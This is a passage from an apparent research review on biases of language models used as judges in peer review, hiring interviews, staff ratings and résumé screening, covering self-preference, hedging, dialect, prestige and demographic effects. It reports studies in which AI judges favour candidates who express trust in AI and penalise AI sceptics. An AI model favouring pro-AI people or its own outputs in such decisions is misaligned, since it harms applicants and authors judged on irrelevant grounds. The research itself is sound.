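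The judges did not favour choices typical of themselves, which is evidence against familiarity as a general explanation for their preferences. It is weaker evidence about recognition, which may depend on wording that these selections did not contain.

### Model-written research papers

Peer review provides a test on longer texts. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same topic as each one. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the models predicted the results. The researchers capped each reported improvement at the level reported in the matching human paper.

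In the current version of the study, all three reviewing models preferred the model-written papers, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Reviewer | Human papers | Model papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | +0.17 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | +0.14 |

Only one of these reviewers comes from the company whose models wrote the papers, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers may prefer features common in model-written papers, which were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary, with 43% distinct words compared with 26% in the human papers. Part of the vocabulary difference comes from length, since longer texts repeat more words.

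A polishing test supports this reading. A language model rewrote parts of the human papers without changing their content, and after it had polished 40%, the average score rose by 0.25, from 5.69 to 5.94. That is about as large as the differences in the table. But Li and colleagues did not ask people whether the polishing had made the papers better, so clearer writing could also explain the increase.

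The model reviewers' scores also seem to depend on a paper's subject. They scored papers about risks, bias and the limitations of models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, although human reviewers had scored the two groups equally. The researchers suspect that training models to give positive responses has made them mark down papers about failures.

Quality is harder to rule out because Li and colleagues checked it only on the 15 pairs in which the reviewing models had most strongly favoured the model-written paper. Two people judged each pair. Of the 30 judgments, 17 favoured the human-written paper, 10 favoured the model's and 3 were ties. If the readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

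Choosing the largest gaps also exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose an unbiased reviewer makes random errors when scoring 100 pairs of equally good papers. In the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model, most of the errors will have favoured the model. Human readers would rate these pairs as equal, so the reviewer would seem biased. The 15 largest gaps in the other direction would make the same reviewer seem biased towards people. A random sample of pairs would have avoided this and shown how often people and models disagree overall.

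### Assisted reviews of assisted papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two other machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted it as assisted if the estimate was above 15%. These were the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

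| | Unassisted review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| Assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers in general, but the increase seemed to be 0.38 points larger for assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this figure. The researchers then looked only at papers that had received both kinds of review, so each paper served as its own control. The extra increase shrank to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant. When they also grouped the papers by quality, using the rating from a separate human review, they found no significant difference in any group.

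Assisted reviews appeared to favour assisted papers because they were especially lenient towards weak papers, which were more often assisted. In the lowest-quality group, 6.2% of papers were assisted, compared with 2.2% in the highest. A modest preference could still exist undetected because some groups were small. The highest-quality group contained only 29 assisted papers.

Score compression can also make a model seem to favor assisted papers when it doesn't. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5, while people give assisted papers an average of 4.3 and unassisted papers 4.9. Compared with people, the model then seems to favor assisted papers by 0.6 points, even though it scores all papers the same. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews, it rated nearly every paper 6 or 7 and seemed to favor assisted papers by 0.63 points. This apparent preference disappeared among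 accepted papers, which people had rated higher.

The two studies' results are compatible because they concern different situations. Li and colleagues had models write whole papers and other models score them, matching the papers by topic but not by quality. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied people who had used a model for part of a paper or review and remained responsible for the result. They controlled for quality much better, but a reviewer who asks a chatbot to improve the wording may already have decided on the rating. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do on its own.

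### Where human readers favour model text

People also sometimes give model-written texts higher marks, as the quality explanation predicts. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined the marks that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, six written by school pupils and the rest by four models, including GPT-4o. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100, and the pupils' essays averaged 53.4.

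Spelling and a suitably formal register together accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. The models got full marks for spelling in every case. Pupils scored 3.1 points higher on creative content and 1.2 points higher on natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on these two criteria, so the pupils' advantage is less certain than the models' advantage in spelling.

The models also gained about 6 of the 40 points for content, so they were not ahead on form alone. But part of the overall difference comes from comparing them with young children, since the gap was 24.8 points at elementary level and 8.6 at high school. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning to tell the two kinds of essay apart, and they guessed the source of each essay as they marked it, so their marks may partly reflect what they thought of AI writing.

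The audit used only six pupils' essays, so it can't show how large the difference would be elsewhere. It does show why "better" needs a definition, because its rubric gives half the marks to expression and so rewards things that models do reliably. A judge that prefers a model's essay under such a rubric may be applying it correctly, even if a teacher looking for original ideas would choose the pupil's.

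### When only the label changes

A label can change a model's verdict on the same text, which neither writing features nor quality can explain. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 judge 30 blog posts the models had written, with true labels, false labels or none. False labels moved a post's share of votes by up to 50 percentage points and its quality ratings by up to 12. The effect was larger when the models had to choose a winner, as was the gender effect in Rozado's study of CVs.

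The "Claude" label generally improved a post's chances of being chosen, and the "Gemini" label reduced them. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% when it could see its name on them. This looks more like a response to a model's reputation than a preference for its own work. The posts covered only ten topics, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

To keep models' reputations from affecting scores, Chae and colleagues told judges only that a selection was their own or another model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points out of 7 compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. Similar labels on research proposals shifted overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10. Real names can have a different effect, as self-preference fell by about 8% when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer. Hiding names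 is therefore sensible but may leave most of the bias in place.

Labelling a text as AI-written usually counts against it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 models and 556 people to choose between passages from a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions in the same styles. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49% of the time. They chose it 30% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% when the researchers swapped them. The labels shifted people's choices in the same direction, but by only 14 points, compared with 34 for the models.

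This makes it unlikely that judges prefer model-written résumés because they recognise them as AI text. The experiment suggests that recognising a résumé as AI text would make judges more likely to mark it down. Literary style is a special case, though, since readers may value human authorship more in a story than in a job application.

The most recent evidence comes from *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), which took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions that declared their use of AI and changed only the declaration. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, wrote 23,652 reviews. None gave significantly lower ratings when the declaration said AI had helped with writing, coding or research than when it said the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower average ratings when it said AI had done all the work.

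Three of the six also significantly penalised papers whose authors said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under their supervision. In a simulation with a single AI reviewer, these penalties raised the rejection rate among otherwise accepted papers to 8 to 18 percentage points above the rate from a repeat review. The study used only one main wording for each level of AI use, and its wording for agents was more explicit than most real statements, so the usual penalty may be smaller. Authors who expect a penalty have a reason to understate what the AI did.

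## Manner of speaking and self-presentation in interviews and staff reviews

Language models tend to mark a hesitant interview answer lower than a confident one with much the same content. Vasu and colleagues found a similar preference when models reviewed research papers. In interviews, however, employers are sometimes hiring partly for a confident manner.

### When style is part of the job

Suppose an interviewer asks two applicants about an achievement at work. One says, "Complaints fell by a third because we changed the packaging." The other says, "I think complaints fell by a third, probably because we changed the packaging." For a sales post, the employer can reasonably prefer the first answer, since a salesperson has to sound confident to customers.

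For a laboratory post, "probably" may count in the second applicant's favour, because it makes the claim more accurate unless someone ruled out other causes. But if the applicant knows the figure, "I think" is only a habit of speech and is irrelevant to the post.

A judge that used style sensibly would therefore penalise the second answer more for the sales post than for the laboratory post. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, also note that scientists value hedging, or softening a claim, while interviewers often take it for uncertainty. Their experiment covered only interviews for software engineers, so it can't show whether models adjust to the job.

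### Hedged and confident answers

The experiment used 100 common interview questions. For each one, the researchers prepared a competent answer, had GPT-4o reword it, and checked by hand that the hedged and confident versions carried the same information. Each simulated interview had ten random questions, with either all hedged or all confident answers. The judge marked each answer from 1 to 5, then used its own marks and reasons to decide whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. Seven open models served as judges, and each assessed 20 interviews in each style.

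| Judge | Hedged | Confident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Average | 2.61 | 3.28 | 0.67 |

One published table lists 3.89 for Phi-4's confident answers, but the overall average and a second table both imply 3.39. The abstract reports that hedged answers scored 25.6% lower, which also looks like a mistake. On these averages, hedged answers scored 20% lower than confident ones, while confident answers scored about 25.5% higher than hedged ones.

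In the verdicts, candidates who hedged were also more often rejected, or advanced only with reservations. Kharchenko and colleagues show this in a chart but don't give the numbers. With a pass mark of 3, a threshold that the researchers' program used, six of the seven models would pass the average confident candidate and fail the average hedged one.

Differences in content probably explain part of the gap. When asked about managing several projects, the hedged candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", while the confident one also mentions task management tools. The judges described 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones as lacking detail. Kharchenko and colleagues read these similar rates as a sign that the content was equal, but hedged answers with slightly less detail would produce the same pattern. A cleaner test would insert "I think" and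 "probably" into a finished answer and change nothing else.

The researchers chose hedging because women do it more than men, but the difference is small. In the interview study they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, which is 4.4 and 4.1 in a 200-word answer. The average woman would therefore lose only a small fraction of the 0.67 points, while anyone who hedges heavily could lose much more.

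Kharchenko and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the gap. Telling the judges not to penalise hedging reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60. Adding examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.52, but the results varied widely between models. OLMoE's gap fell from 0.64 to 0.16, while Gemma's rose from 0.65 to 0.73. One of the examples may also have taught the judges to ignore relevant information. It treats a candidate who "learned about your recent expansion" as equal to one who believes they "saw something about" it, though the second may well know less.

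Further training on pairs of answers reduced the average gap to 0.23, which the researchers report as a 66% reduction. But the 0.23 average excludes Command R+ and Llama 3.3-70B, which they lacked the resources to train, and Llama 3.3-70B had by far the largest gap. The five models they did train started from an average of 0.55, so the average gap for those models fell by 59%.

A model with a smaller gap is not necessarily a better judge. The training rewarded models for giving both versions the same score and for keeping scores low, but not for distinguishing strong answers from weak ones, so a model that gave every answer a 1 would meet the objective perfectly.

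### Interviews from Britain and India

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) used real interviews with 100 students at an Indian university and 100 people in the UK and Ireland whose first language was English. Each person recorded video answers to five general questions, which OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper transcribed. The researchers replaced names and places with placeholders, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. Technical faults reduced the sample to 99 transcripts from the Indian group and 95 from the UK and Ireland group.

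Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower marks than the British ones for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. Median marks ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British group. For self-promotion, only GPT-4o's marks differed significantly between the groups.

The researchers then adjusted for sentence length, readability, vocabulary variety, and the share of hedging and assertive words. The British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling. Hedging words were not significantly related to any of the scores. This is compatible with the benchmark, whose candidates hedged throughout, but it suggests that hedging explains little of the difference in scores between ordinary interviews.

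It is unclear whether the remaining gap is bias. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older. People with more work experience have more to tell, which could explain why storytelling showed the largest gap. Also, no human recruiter marked the transcripts. A better comparison would match the groups by age and experience and have both Indian and British recruiters mark the same interviews.

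Rao and colleagues also tested 50 of the Indian transcripts with eight different names each, which signalled different combinations of gender, caste, and northern or southern origin. GPT-4o's marks did not differ significantly by caste or region, and a small gender effect on two of the marks disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

Changing the name while leaving the language alone made little difference to the mark, whereas marks for transcripts with no names differed by almost half a point between countries. Every name in the test was Indian, so the experiment didn't test whether a name that suggests another nationality, such as a British name on an Indian transcript, would have changed the mark. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that the models respond to language and ignore names.

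### Dialect, second languages and transcription errors

Evidence on dialect is stronger, because researchers can write the same content in two dialects. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 15 short self-introductions in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes-or-no questions about each version in early 2026.

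On average, the models judged the AAVE version hireable 30.5 percentage points less often. All 19 models showed a gap in this direction, and the gap was significant for 14 of them. They also judged the AAVE version to have a professional tone 77 points less often. That larger gap is less surprising, because the question is about style and not about the person. A few jobs, such as copy-editing, do require standard written English, but this can't justify judging someone less hireable in general.

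In a separate test, names had the opposite effect. The same models judged people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors look for but did not address the less visible response to dialect. The study did not test this explanation. A company that checked its software only by swapping names could miss a large penalty for dialect.

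The exact size of that penalty in hiring is uncertain. Fifteen introductions are a small sample, and Törnberg added AAVE features systematically, while a real applicant might use fewer of them in an interview.

The penalty may also depend on whether models compare people side by side. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated AAVE tweets less favourably than standard versions with the same meaning, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened it further. The gender gap Rozado found also grew when models had to choose between two CVs, so scoring applicants separately may reduce these biases as well as order effects. But tweets are very different from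 interview answers, and the models (Llama 3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini) are no longer current.

There is less evidence on second-language speakers. Kharchenko and colleagues tested answers without articles such as "the" and "a", which learners of English often drop if their first language has none. Four of the seven judges treated these answers differently from the standard versions, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers report only p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if it were due to chance, so the size of the effect is unknown.

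Speech recognition can add errors to a transcript before the judge reads it. If a program garbles a clear sentence, even a fair judge may mark the speaker down. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that Whisper can be less accurate for non-Western accents. They checked 30% of their transcripts and found that most errors involved names, which they then removed, but smaller errors could still have lowered the Indian speakers' marks. Researchers can measure this effect by having the judge mark both the automatic transcript and a human-corrected one from the same recording, then comparing the difference across accents.

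### What candidates say about AI

Candidates also present themselves through their opinions. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether models favour people who trust AI. They took 566 real résumés that had a self-introduction and didn't mention AI, and had GPT-4o rewrite the introduction in four ways without changing the facts:

- The trusting version expresses strong confidence in AI and automation.
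- The neutral version treats AI as a practical tool.
- The sceptical version shows knowledge of AI but insists on human checks.
- The generalist version does not mention AI.

Seven models then compared versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders. The scores below are wins minus losses per 100 comparisons, so a version that won 75 and lost 25 would score +50. The last column comes from comparisons between different people in the same line of work.

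| Comparison | GPT-4o, same résumé | All seven models, same résumé | All seven models, different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting over sceptical | +81 | +42 to +81 | +1 to +19 |
| Neutral over sceptical | +79 | +16 to +81 | +3 to +17 |
| Generalist over sceptical | +13 | +6 to +62 | 0 to +6 |
| Trusting over generalist | +81 | +17 to +81 | 0 to +9 |
| Trusting over neutral | +37 | −34 to +37 | −2 to +3 |

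Candidates who expressed trust in AI did better than sceptical ones with every judge, but not consistently better than neutral ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the neutral version clearly did better. The more reliable pattern is a penalty for scepticism and a bonus for mentioning AI favourably or neutrally.

Some of this preference could be reasonable, since an office that relies on AI tools may want people who are used to them, and the sceptical candidates might insist on manual checks that slow the work down. But GPT-4o showed similar preferences among chefs and fitness workers, whose jobs rarely depend on AI. The sceptical candidates also had relevant strengths, since checking a machine's output is useful in many jobs.

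Attitude mattered much less when the candidates were different people. Mao and colleagues compared each pair twice, swapping the candidates' attitudes the second time. If the same person won both times, they counted the result as a tie, because attitude had not decided it. The advantage of trusting over sceptical candidates fell to about 7 or less for six of the models and to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. As with the order of CVs, attitude probably matters most when candidates are otherwise close.

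Telling GPT-4o to ignore candidates' attitudes to AI backfired. Its preference for trusting over neutral candidates reversed, from +37 to −42, and its preference for generalists over sceptics rose from +13 to +82. Mao and colleagues got better results from a form that scored skills, impact and professionalism separately and recorded the attitude in a field that did not count towards the score. The form reduced the preference for trusting over generalist candidates from +81 to +14, but it still raised the preference for generalists over sceptics to +63.

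Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary models predicted for it by about 10%. This supports the idea that models attach extra value to AI itself, but it doesn't show how they would treat the person doing the job.

### Models that rate employees

Assessment by software can continue after someone is hired. Carrier Management (2025) describes a workplace system that analyses how employees handle tasks such as customer queries or coding, and lets managers give its analysis a thumbs up or down. A few studies have directly tested language models on this kind of assessment, though mostly for accuracy. *From Text to Insight* (2024), for example, found that GPT-4 rated work output reliably.

 

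In the most detailed test, *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) used GPT-5-mini in three settings. They first asked it to rate the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, giving it only each person's name and company. On an ordinary five-point scale, about 60% received the middle rating, "meets expectations". Human managers' ratings cluster in the same way, and both the model and the managers rarely give the lowest grades.

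A stricter scale hardly reduced the model's leniency. When Rilke and Sliwka told it to give a 1 to the worst 20% of chief executives, it gave a 1 to only 0.2% of all those it rated. Rating five executives at once raised this to 0.8%. Even without an objective ranking of chief executives, we can tell that these ratings were too lenient, because the correct share is 20% by definition.

In the second setting, GPT-5-mini rated short job applications that it had written to five set levels of quality. On the ordinary scale, its ratings differed from the intended level by an average of 0.75 points when it saw one application at a time, and 0.51 points when it saw five. Rating people in groups may therefore reduce score compression, but it would also bring back the risk of order effects.

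In the third setting, ratings could be checked against a correct answer. Workers had typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images across ten pages. Raters saw a worker's result on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's overall percentage. Human raters gave almost 10 points more when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change. They were also closer to the workers' actual percentages than the human ratings were, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

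The model's ratings followed a simple formula almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page shown

A worker with 3 out of 10 correct would get 20.2 + 0.525 × 30 = 36. This is closer to the overall average of 42.5 than the page result of 30 is, and it should be, because someone who does badly on one page will usually do somewhat better on the others. Moving ratings towards the middle is correct when the evidence is this thin, but it is an error when the evidence is clear, as with a plainly excellent essay.

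The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can use performance figures without being swayed by a bonus, but a spreadsheet could apply the same formula, and the experiment did not involve written reviews or manner of speaking. Managers may also undo the benefit. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings. The bias returned because they wanted to protect relationships at work.

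### Written reviews and promotions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model rates an employee lower for a hesitant self-evaluation, or whether it favours a staff review that it drafted itself. Nor does any seem to have directly tested how manner of speaking affects a model's decisions about promotion. Rozado's 24 situations included promotions, but that study measured the effect of order and used no interviews or reviews. *Taking It Easy* (Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer, 2024) had models such as ChatGPT-3.5 score the text of appraisals, but its aim was to compare ready-made models with specially trained ones.

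If the penalty for hedging in the hiring studies extends to staff reviews, modest employees would get lower scores for describing the same work less boldly. Self-ratings could add to this. In a field study at a multinational financial firm, described by Harvard Kennedy School, women rated themselves lower than men did, and women of colour gave themselves the lowest ratings. A model that used those ratings without adjustment would reproduce the difference, even if it had no bias of its own.

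Managers' reviews can also differ by gender. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on teacher evaluations drafted by a model, cites earlier research in which women received vaguer praise and less specific advice than men. A model that rated staff from such reviews would have less evidence of what the women had achieved.

Self-preference is also a risk when a manager drafts a review with the same model that later rates it. Xu and colleagues measured self-preference only in applicants' summaries. A staff review is longer and describes someone other than its writer, so the effect could differ in size.

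An employer could run a test to help separate a model's preference for its own writing from a general preference for model-written text. For each employee, the manager and two different models would each write a review from the same notes, using the same facts and about the same number of words. Both models would then rate all three reviews, and the employer would compare the two models' ratings of each one.

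## Names, group membership and prestige

An assessor can also react to who someone is, whatever they wrote or said. Deference to authority, one of the twelve judge biases catalogued in *Justice or Prejudice?*, means giving a text more credit because a respected person or institution stands behind it. Group favouritism means treating people differently because of their gender, race or disability, and the best-known evidence of it comes from human employers. Models defer to famous universities, as people do. Most recent models reverse human employers' racial preference, while the results on gender depend on the job and on what the model has to decide.

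### The author's university

Peer review is a good place to test for deference to prestige, because the reviewer has the whole paper and the author's university should add little. *Justice in Judgment* used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Nine models rated each paper from 1 to 10, with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, and only the author's details changed between versions of a paper.

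All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the highly ranked university the better rating in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%; the rest were ties. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 15.3% and 6.2%. Some reviews mentioned the university. One treated a Carnegie Mellon affiliation as a good sign, and another, by Gemini, treated an affiliation in Lagos as a hint that the authors might lack resources.

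The effect can change decisions. When a paper listed a highly ranked university, QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers and rejected 3.2% of previously accepted ones. When it listed a lower-ranked university, the model accepted 17.5% and rejected 7.9%. The lower-ranked university meant about four or five fewer acceptances per 100 papers. Models also tended to prefer senior researchers to undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in leading venues to authors with none.

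### Stated ratings and token probabilities

Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The stated rating is the most probable one. The researchers also calculated an expected rating, which uses all the probabilities:

expected rating = sum of r × P(r), for r from 1 to 10

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of rating a paper 6 and a 40% chance of rating it 7 when the paper comes from a famous university. The expected rating is 6.40. If the chances are 65% and 35% when the same paper comes from an obscure university, the expected rating is 6.35. The model outputs a 6 both times, so the output doesn't show its preference for the famous university.

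Ministral 8B's stated ratings favoured the highly ranked university in only 4.3% of comparisons on accepted papers, but its expected ratings did so in 68.6%. *Justice in Judgment* suggests that post-training, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a model to follow instructions and social norms, may hide such preferences without removing them.

Rounding to whole numbers is a simpler explanation. The table leaves out ties and gives the highly ranked university's share of the remaining comparisons, calculated from the published figures for accepted papers.

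| Model | Ties, stated ratings | Share of the rest | Ties, expected ratings | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94.2% | 74% | 4.8% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 97.2% | 61% | 15.5% | 67% |
| Mistral Small | 80.5% | 72% | 4.9% | 69% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.5% | 70% | 20.5% | 63% |

Using expected ratings breaks most of the ties, but the preference among comparisons that aren't tied is about as lopsided as before. If post-training had taught these models to conceal a preference, their stated ratings would probably be more even than their expected ratings. The percentages don't measure the size of the effect, since a difference of 0.01 counts as a win.

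Small hidden differences can still matter. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example would give a 7 to the famous university in 40 of 100 reviews and to the obscure one in 35.

### The same deference in other fields

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit of GPT-4o-mini on ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading journal that covers all the sciences. They attributed each paper to authors at Harvard, Stanford or a little-known public university in the same state as one of these. The model acted as both editor and reviewer, and gave 402,500 responses.

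In every field, papers from the little-known universities received lower quality scores. The effect on rejections was smaller and mostly not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One exception was that women fared worse relative to men at the little-known universities than at the famous ones, in both reviewers' scores and recommendations to reject. All ten papers had passed review at a leading journal, so the audit can't show whether a famous university's name would save a weak paper from rejection.

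Human reviewers also favour prestigious institutions. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions. They suggest that models still copy this preference because developers have trained them to avoid bias by race and gender, but not by institution. The suggestion fits the results, but neither audit tested it or covered the leading models of 2026.

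Removing the authors' names from a paper may not hide their identities from a model. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

### Gender, race and disability in 29 models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation they built 100 applicants, drawing their education, skills and experience from labour-market data. Every résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of stated gender (man or woman), race (Black or White) and disability (with or without). Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants with different qualifications.

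A regression then separated the effect of group membership from the effects of qualifications and order:

ln[P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β × difference in group + effects of qualifications and order

The odds of choosing a group member over an equally qualified rival are e^β, so group membership makes no difference when β is 0. The table shows the results for the 20 post-trained models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third column converts β into the chance that the group member is chosen. The last column comes from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers.

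| Group | β | Chance against an equal rival | Selection rate, models | Positive replies, human employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +0.119 | 53% | +13% | +4% |
| Black applicants, compared with White | +0.079 | 52% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled applicants, compared with others | −0.066 | 48% | −6% | −41% |

Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black applicants. Some models favoured disabled applicants and others penalised them, but the average effect was a penalty. Wang and colleagues compare the advantage for women to the effect of about one more year of education.

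At least for race, models and employers clearly lean in opposite directions, but the size of the difference is uncertain. One reason is that the employers decided whether to reply to an application, while the models had to pick one of two people whose race and disability status were stated. The size also depends on which human study is used for comparison. In a study of 108 large American companies, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer replies, so the models' preference is about as large as the companies' but in the opposite direction.

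### What post-training changed

Nine of the 29 models were base models, which have learned from ordinary text but not had post-training. Wang and colleagues compared them with post-trained versions of the same models, in ten pairs. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

These percentages are large partly because the starting points were small. By the same conversion as before, women's chance against an equal rival rose from about 50.6% to 53.2%, and Black applicants' chance rose from 50.5% to 52.4%. Disabled applicants' chance fell from 49.1% to 47.8%.

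Base models also barely responded to qualifications, which means they chose almost at random. When post-training makes a model's choices more consistent, any small preference it already had will look bigger, even if the training taught it nothing new about groups. The weights on qualifications show the size of this effect, since they rose to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size.

The advantages for women and Black applicants rose to about 5 times their original size, somewhat more than the weights on qualifications did. The penalty for disability rose to 2.5 times its original size, less than those weights did. Post-training therefore seems to have added to the preference for women and Black applicants. The evidence that it taught models to penalise disability is weaker, because that penalty shrank relative to the importance of qualifications. But the absolute penalty, which is what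 matters to a disabled applicant, still grew.

To explain why disability differs, Wang and colleagues examined the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open data. In the safety data, conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Inside the larger Olmo-3 model, post-training also made words for women and Black applicants push the decision towards selection, and words for disability push it slightly towards rejection by the final layer. The shortage of such conversations about disability is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is a correlation in one model family. Researchers could test it by adding material about disability to the data and retraining the model.

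When a résumé listed no work experience, the post-trained models marked down women, Black applicants and disabled applicants more than others. First-time applicants in these groups may therefore lose some or all of the advantage that experienced ones would have.

### Chosen more often but offered less

A model can favor women for a job and still propose lower salaries for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) gave models matched résumés and compared the salaries they proposed for men and women. When the models played an ordinary recruiter under one set of instructions, GPT-4o-mini proposed $1,774 more for men, GPT-3.5 $2,297 more and DeepSeek $3,486 more. Another set of instructions roughly halved the gap for two of them, to $899 for GPT-4o-mini and $1,130 for GPT-3.5.

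GPT-4o-mini does not generally rate women lower. In *FAIRE* (2025), a test of résumé scoring, it favoured female candidates. The two results are compatible if the model suggests a salary by predicting what the person would earn. Women earn less than men on average, and a model trained on text about real salaries may reproduce that difference even if post-training has changed how it chooses between applicants. Neither study tested this explanation. An employer that checked only which applicants passed screening would miss the pay gap.

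### Opposite gaps in different occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, found that models can treat men and women equally on average but unequally in many individual occupations. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, about 60 per model for each occupation, and the researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt. Models also screened the applications and recommended pay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the design separated the effects of the résumés' wording from those of the later evaluation.

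The average gap in screening scores between women and men was close to zero. Women did worse in some occupations where most workers are men, and better in some where most are women. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI who did not work on the study, put the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. In occupations with fewer than 10% women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Recommended pay averaged 1.6% less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

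The average gap between men and women can hide bias within occupations. Suppose a model takes two points off women who apply to be electricians and two points off men who apply to be nurses. If the four groups of applicants (men and women in each occupation) are the same size, the average gap is zero, even though the model is biased in both occupations. In a real labour market, most electricians are men and most nurses are women, so the model would favour the majority in each occupation and penalise the few people who try to enter a field dominated by the other gender.

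Asking the models to be neutral left most of the bias in place. Asking them to favour women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the original gap. Mao and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4o to ignore candidates' attitudes to AI.

The study may describe an earlier generation of models, since some or all of the six are probably at least two years old. Elass (2024) registered the plan in May 2024, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, and Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented findings that December.

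### Clues that remain without a name

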